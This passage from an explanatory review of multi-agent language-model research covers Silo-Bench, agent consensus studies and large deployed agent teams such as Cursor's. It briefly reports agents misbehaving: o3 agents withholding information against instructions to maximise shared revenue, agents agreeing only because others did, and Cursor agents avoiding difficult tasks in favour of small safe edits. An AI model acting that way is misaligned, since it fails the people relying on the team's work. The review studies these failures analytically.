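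On Minecraft planning, a single agent scored 56.8% and the groups scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Each step in these tasks depends on the last. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that all of them could already see. Using several agents changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of group.

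Even when a group outperforms a single agent, its messages may not be the reason, because several agents also make several attempts. *PACE* (2026) recommends first running one model repeatedly, with the same number of tokens as the group, and taking the most common answer. The independent groups in Kim and colleagues' study do not provide this test, because their aggregator joined the answers without voting.

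### Silo-Bench: every agent must know the answer

A group may have no choice but to communicate if its members hold different information. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, gave each agent a share of some data and asked the whole group for one answer. The benchmark has 30 tasks of three kinds:

- **Collecting.** Each agent can send a partial result to one collector, for example to find the largest number in all the lists.
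- **Passing along.** Each agent mainly needs results from its neighbours, for example to calculate a running total.
- **Reshuffling.** Any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort all the numbers.

The groups had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents and no appointed leader, and they could run for up to 100 rounds. Each group used one of three open models from 2025 and communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Each of the 54 combinations of group size, model and communication method was tested on 30 tasks, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

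A run counts as a success only if every agent submits the right answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate, at 36.9%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B at 8.2%. The table shows DeepSeek's results in per cent.

| Tasks | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Passing along | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
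| Reshuffling | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The published success rates may even be too high. DeepSeek attempted each task six times per channel, once at each group size, so an all-or-nothing success rate would be a multiple of one sixth. But the paper lists rates such as 52% and 99%. These look like the average share of agents that had the right answer, and the rates would be lower if they counted only attempts in which every agent was right.

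#### Gathering information and using it

Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit. For collecting tasks, this was the share of agents whose answer came close to the right one. For reshuffling tasks such as sorting, it measured how much of the answer was in the right order. On collecting tasks, DeepSeek scored 88.0% for partial credit but 62.0% for success. On reshuffling tasks with at least 50 agents, success was zero and partial credit was 8 to 16%.

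Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gathered information but failed to combine it, since they could hardly have come so close to the correct answers without much of the data. In one log, an agent had received everything it needed for a count but submitted 619 instead of 620.

However, partial credit measures the answers, not what each agent had received. An agent that is missing a single message can also come close to the correct total. In the roughly 300 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, the most common problem was that an agent submitted before it had heard from enough others (37.2%). In 29.9% of runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6% an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. A run could have more than one of these problems. In one group of 100, an agent submitted a checksum after hearing from only 28 agents. Agents therefore did fail to combine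 information, but many also failed to gather it.

The number of messages did not appear to be the limit. With 100 agents, DeepSeek's agents sent about 14 messages each on average, or nearly 1,400 in total, whereas a hub needs 198 to collect a result from each of the other 99 agents and send them the answer.

The large tasks were hard for a single agent too. When GPT-OSS-120B received all the data, its success rate on collecting tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth. The groups' success rate fell from 82.0% to 10.0%. The group figures here do not match those in the paper's main table, so the exact gap between the single agent and the groups is uncertain. Silo-Bench is a good test of whether agents can pool data, but this amount of data does not require a hundred agents, because each agent's share averaged only about 300 tokens and a hundred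 shares would fit easily in one context window.

Other tests had similar results. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) describes HiddenBench, on which groups whose members each hold part of the information reason much worse than a single agent that has all of it. In *AgentWorld* (2026), where agents collaborate on long tasks such as construction and trading, every model's partial score was again higher than its full success rate. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, 44.1 per task, but ranked third of the four main models, with a success rate of 36.0%.

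#### Direct messages, broadcasts and shared files

No channel was best for all three models. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all tasks and group sizes.

| Channel | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9 | 20.3 | 10.5 |
| Broadcasts | 40.4 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| Shared files | 31.5 | 16.0 | 9.5 |

With direct messages, an agent has to decide whom to contact. Broadcasting removes that decision, but each agent then has to pick out what matters from everyone's messages. Liu and colleagues think that models differ in which of these two tasks they handle better. GPT-OSS-120B agents also wrote nearly four times as many tokens per round with direct messages as with broadcasts.

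Shared files avoid both problems in principle, because an agent can read only what it needs. But the agent has to know that the file exists, and what it reads may be out of date. In Silo-Bench, the later of two writes to the same file replaced the earlier one, so an agent that added its result to an old copy could erase a teammate's result.

The best way to communicate also depends on the task. When DeepSeek's agents counted a word across all the lists, they scored 100% with broadcasts, 70% with shared files and 52% with direct messages. When they had to balance a workload, they scored 63% with shared files, 32% with broadcasts and 3% with direct messages. Each figure comes from only six runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

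#### Leaders and checkpoints

Some groups developed a leader, which Liu and colleagues define as an agent that receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On reshuffling tasks, groups with a leader never succeeded, while groups without one succeeded 33.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the leader could not handle so much data. Group size may also explain part of the difference. In a pair, an agent would need to receive more than three quarters of all messages to count as a leader, so leaders were probably more common in larger groups, which did worse anyway.

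A leader worked well when the task suited one. In one run, five agents had to find an average, and they finished within four rounds. Four sent their local results to the fifth, which calculated the answer and sent it back, and all five checked it before submitting. Liu and colleagues found explicit checks of this kind in the successful runs they examined. A round of planning before the agents exchanged data also helped. With direct messages, it raised DeepSeek's success on reshuffling tasks from 11.5% to 17.8%.

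### From ten agents to twenty

Agents can also fail because they do not share information they have. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a simulated company in which each agent always has two tasks and needs four pieces of information for each, most of them held by other agents. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, a public directory lists who has each one, and every agent has instructions to maximise the company's total revenue. Groups of ten agents played for 20 rounds.

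Yadav and colleagues then doubled the group to 20 agents. They report a dramatic fall in efficiency, for example from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these two figures measure different things. The ten-agent figure is the share of tasks submitted once an agent had everything it needed. The 20-agent figure is the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most the group could complete. The table uses this second measure for both group sizes, with a maximum of 200 tasks for ten agents.

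| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| o3 | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 6.8% |

On this measure, six of the eight models became less efficient, most of them modestly. Most of the larger groups still completed more tasks in total, but DeepSeek-R1 completed slightly fewer with 20 agents (81.6) than with ten (84.4). Its results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

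Group size had little to do with the low score for o3, a more capable model than o3-mini. When software answered every request, o3 completed 94.9% of the possible tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it completed 15.2%. One of its agents wrote that it would wait for replies "before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although agents kept the information they sent.

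Yadav and colleagues added a few lines to the prompt telling agents to ask for everything they needed, send what others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was ready. Completed tasks roughly doubled for GPT-5-mini and rose by 82.6% for o3. Giving agents a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's total.

### Getting a group to agree

Agents can fail to agree even when none of them prefers a particular answer. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this by asking agents to settle on a single number. Every agent could write to every other, but the groups did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions rather than agreement on a corrupted value.

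*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this test used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and shows that ordinary software can fix much of the problem. In classical theory, a group can agree despite *B* members that send false or inconsistent values if it has at least 3*B* + 1 members, so a group of ten can tolerate three. Agents that relied on their prompts failed to agree even with far fewer faulty members than this limit allows. The researchers then gave each agent a software filter that ignores the most extreme values it receives. This restored agreement when every agent could hear every other, and improved it in networks with fewer connections.

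The method suits numbers because a program can sort and combine them. Agents choosing between plans or sentences need another method, such as the fixed voting procedure that helped five agents find a meeting time in MASBench.

#### When a majority grows

A simple model shows why a large group might fail to settle. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses a formula by De Marzo, Castellano and García for the chance that an agent adopts the majority's opinion:

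*P* = ½ × (tanh(*βm*) + 1)

Here *m* is the majority's lead, as a share of the group, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows a majority. (The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.)

Suppose 55 of 100 agents think the client means Springfield, Illinois, and 45 think Massachusetts, so *m* is 0.1. If *β* is 2, each agent chooses Illinois with a probability of about 60%, and the majority tends to grow, reaching around 69% in the following round and eventually levelling off near 98%. If *β* is 0.5, which is below the dividing line of 1, the probability is only 52.5%, and the group drifts back towards an even split.

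For some models, *β* falls as the group grows, and beyond a certain size the group no longer reaches consensus. A model's *β* in a small group is a poor guide to what that size will be. GPT-4o had a small-group *β* of about 7 and DeepSeek about 1.9, but GPT-4o stopped reaching consensus at a smaller group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to how well a model can identify the balance of opinion when it sees many other agents' views.

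Other simple models of group opinion may not apply to language models. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested the classical assumption that each member moves towards an average of its neighbours' opinions. The assumption predicted single steps reasonably well but gave the wrong final opinion for the group.

#### Agreement without evidence

Consensus is of little use if the agreed answer is wrong. In the example above, a strong tendency to follow the majority would send the client to Illinois even if only the 45 had read the request properly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,913 logs in which agents agreed too early or without checking the answer. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because others did, or treated the agreement as evidence. In 571, an early answer set the direction of the discussion and the group never moved away from it.

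Talking can also make agreement harder. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that, in a game where agents had competing preferences, most of the open models formed smaller agreeing groups when they could write to their neighbours than when they could not communicate. With communication, most did no better than agents that moved at random.

Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide up a set of goals, and when several wanted the same one, each decided separately how to resolve the conflict. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. Agreement was 99.0% with Gemma 4 12B, but 70.7% and 60.6% with two Llama models. However, 82% of the conflicts involved only two agents, so the results are weak evidence about agreement among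 a hundred.

These agents also ran on the same model as their partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents that have to work with independently built partners, as they might over A2A. Even in very simple tests, agents running on leading models struggled, largely because they did not understand the coordination problem well and reasoned poorly about what their partners believed.

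### Large teams in use

Despite these results, companies now run teams of far more than three or four agents. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* uses up to 300 subagents at once, and the company says it is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It saves time, but probably not tokens. If a job used all 300 subagents and ran only 4.5 times as fast, that would mean the system could not divide about 22% of the original work.

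Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has run hundreds of agents on one codebase for weeks. The agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, according to a company post quoted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026).

Cursor first had agents coordinate as equals through locks, which let one agent change something while the others wait. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of Cursor's post, reports that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three, because agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or failed while holding one. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the same thing first. This was less fragile, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits.

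A hierarchy worked. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. A later version ran thousands of agents under a single top-level planner, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor still calls coordination "a hard problem". Some agents run for far too long, and the system needs periodic fresh starts to keep them from drifting from the task.

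A coordinator need not use many tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system for automated research in which the coordinating agent used 0.24 to 0.51% of all tokens, compared with 8.39 to 10.70% in a rival design. Much of the rival coordinator's use came from the long history it kept in its context. The first coordinator's share of the cost was also small, at 1.20 to 2.29%, but higher than its share of tokens because the coordinator could reuse less of the text it had already processed.

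These systems are consistent with Silo-Bench because they do not require every agent to know the whole answer. A worker agent in Cursor's system needs only its own task and the relevant code. Anthropic's 1,000 agents had a proof checker, so they did not have to persuade one another that a result was right. Teams of this size look most practical when the work divides into parts that can each be checked without relying on the agents' agreement.

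For the trip to Springfield, a travel company could let only one agent change the destination in the booking record. The other agents could then check the record before booking a hotel or a car, instead of voting on the city.
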